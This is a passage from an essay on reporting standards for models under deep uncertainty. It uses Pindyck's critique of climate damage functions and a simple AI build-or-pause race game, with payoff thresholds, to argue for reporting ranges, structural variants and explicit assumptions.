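Climate economists have argued about similar problems for years. Their *integrated assessment models* combine a simplified climate with a simplified economy to estimate how much harm a tonne of carbon dioxide does. In 2013 the economist Robert Pindyck argued that we learn "very little" about climate policy from these models and that they give policymakers an illusion of precision. Modellers could greatly change the results by choosing a different discount rate, which sets how much future losses count today. They had almost no theory or data to support their *damage functions*, which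 convert warming into economic losses. The models were also of little use for assessing catastrophic warming, the possibility that Pindyck thought mattered most.

Two climate damage functions show the problem. William Nordhaus used one in which warming of T degrees reduces economic output to 1/(1 + (T/20.46)²) of what it would have been. Martin Weitzman proposed adding (T/6.081)^6.754 to the denominator.

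| Warming | Output lost, Nordhaus | Output lost, Weitzman |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5°C | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| 6°C | 8% | 50% |
| 12°C | 26% | 99% |

The two formulas nearly agree at 2.5°C, so evidence from mild warming can't show which one is right about extreme warming.

Defenders of the models replied that governments need some kind of model to set climate policy. Some suggested giving each uncertain parameter a probability distribution and running many simulations. Pindyck answered in 2017 that this would achieve nothing, because nobody knows the right distributions either. He preferred a simpler approach that relied openly on expert opinion. Other modellers had long said that they wanted insights rather than numbers.

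Pindyck's criticism is strongest against models used to produce a single figure, and weaker against those used to find a threshold or to show which assumption a conclusion depends on. His alternative, relying on expert opinion, would also be less useful for AI, since experts remain deeply divided on the risk even after long debate.

### Standards for reporting a model

Modellers can avoid many of these problems by reporting more than their preferred result. Henrion and colleagues showed which option was best for each platform at each weight placed on strict compliance, so readers could look up the answer for their own values. They also published the model, which an oil company and a sportfishing group ran themselves, according to *Rigs to reefs a win-win for stakeholders* (Henrion, 2015).

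A useful report on the build-or-pause game would give ranges and thresholds instead of one recommendation. If D is between 9 and 99 times W and the rival pauses, a player should build when q is below 1% and pause when q is above 10%. Between 1% and 10%, the better choice depends on D.

The report should also vary the model's structure. Suppose D is 9W and the two systems fail independently, each with probability q. A second builder then adds q(1 − q)D to the expected loss from catastrophe and avoids an expected loss of (1 − q)W from losing the race. So pausing is the best reply to a builder when q is above W/D, or about 11.1%.

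| Value of q | If only the winner's system can fail | If both systems can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10% to 11.1% | Coordination game | Coordination game |
| Above 11.1% | Coordination game | Harmony game |

Mutual pausing is stable above 10% in both versions. Whether it also requires trust depends on which version is right, so a modeller who reports a conclusion about trust should also say which systems can fail.

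Modellers should say in advance what would change their conclusion, because this makes it harder to explain away inconvenient evidence later. In this game, evidence that a pause carries its own risk of catastrophe would raise the 10% threshold, and evidence that a rival could catch up with a side that cheats would lower it.

Readers also need to know what the modeller proved and what was assumed. The modeller proved algebraically that the thresholds follow from the payoffs, but assumed that there are two players who each choose once and that a pause costs nothing. Nobody has measured q, W or D. Simulation results need a separate label, because a pattern that appears for every parameter value tested may fail for an untested one.
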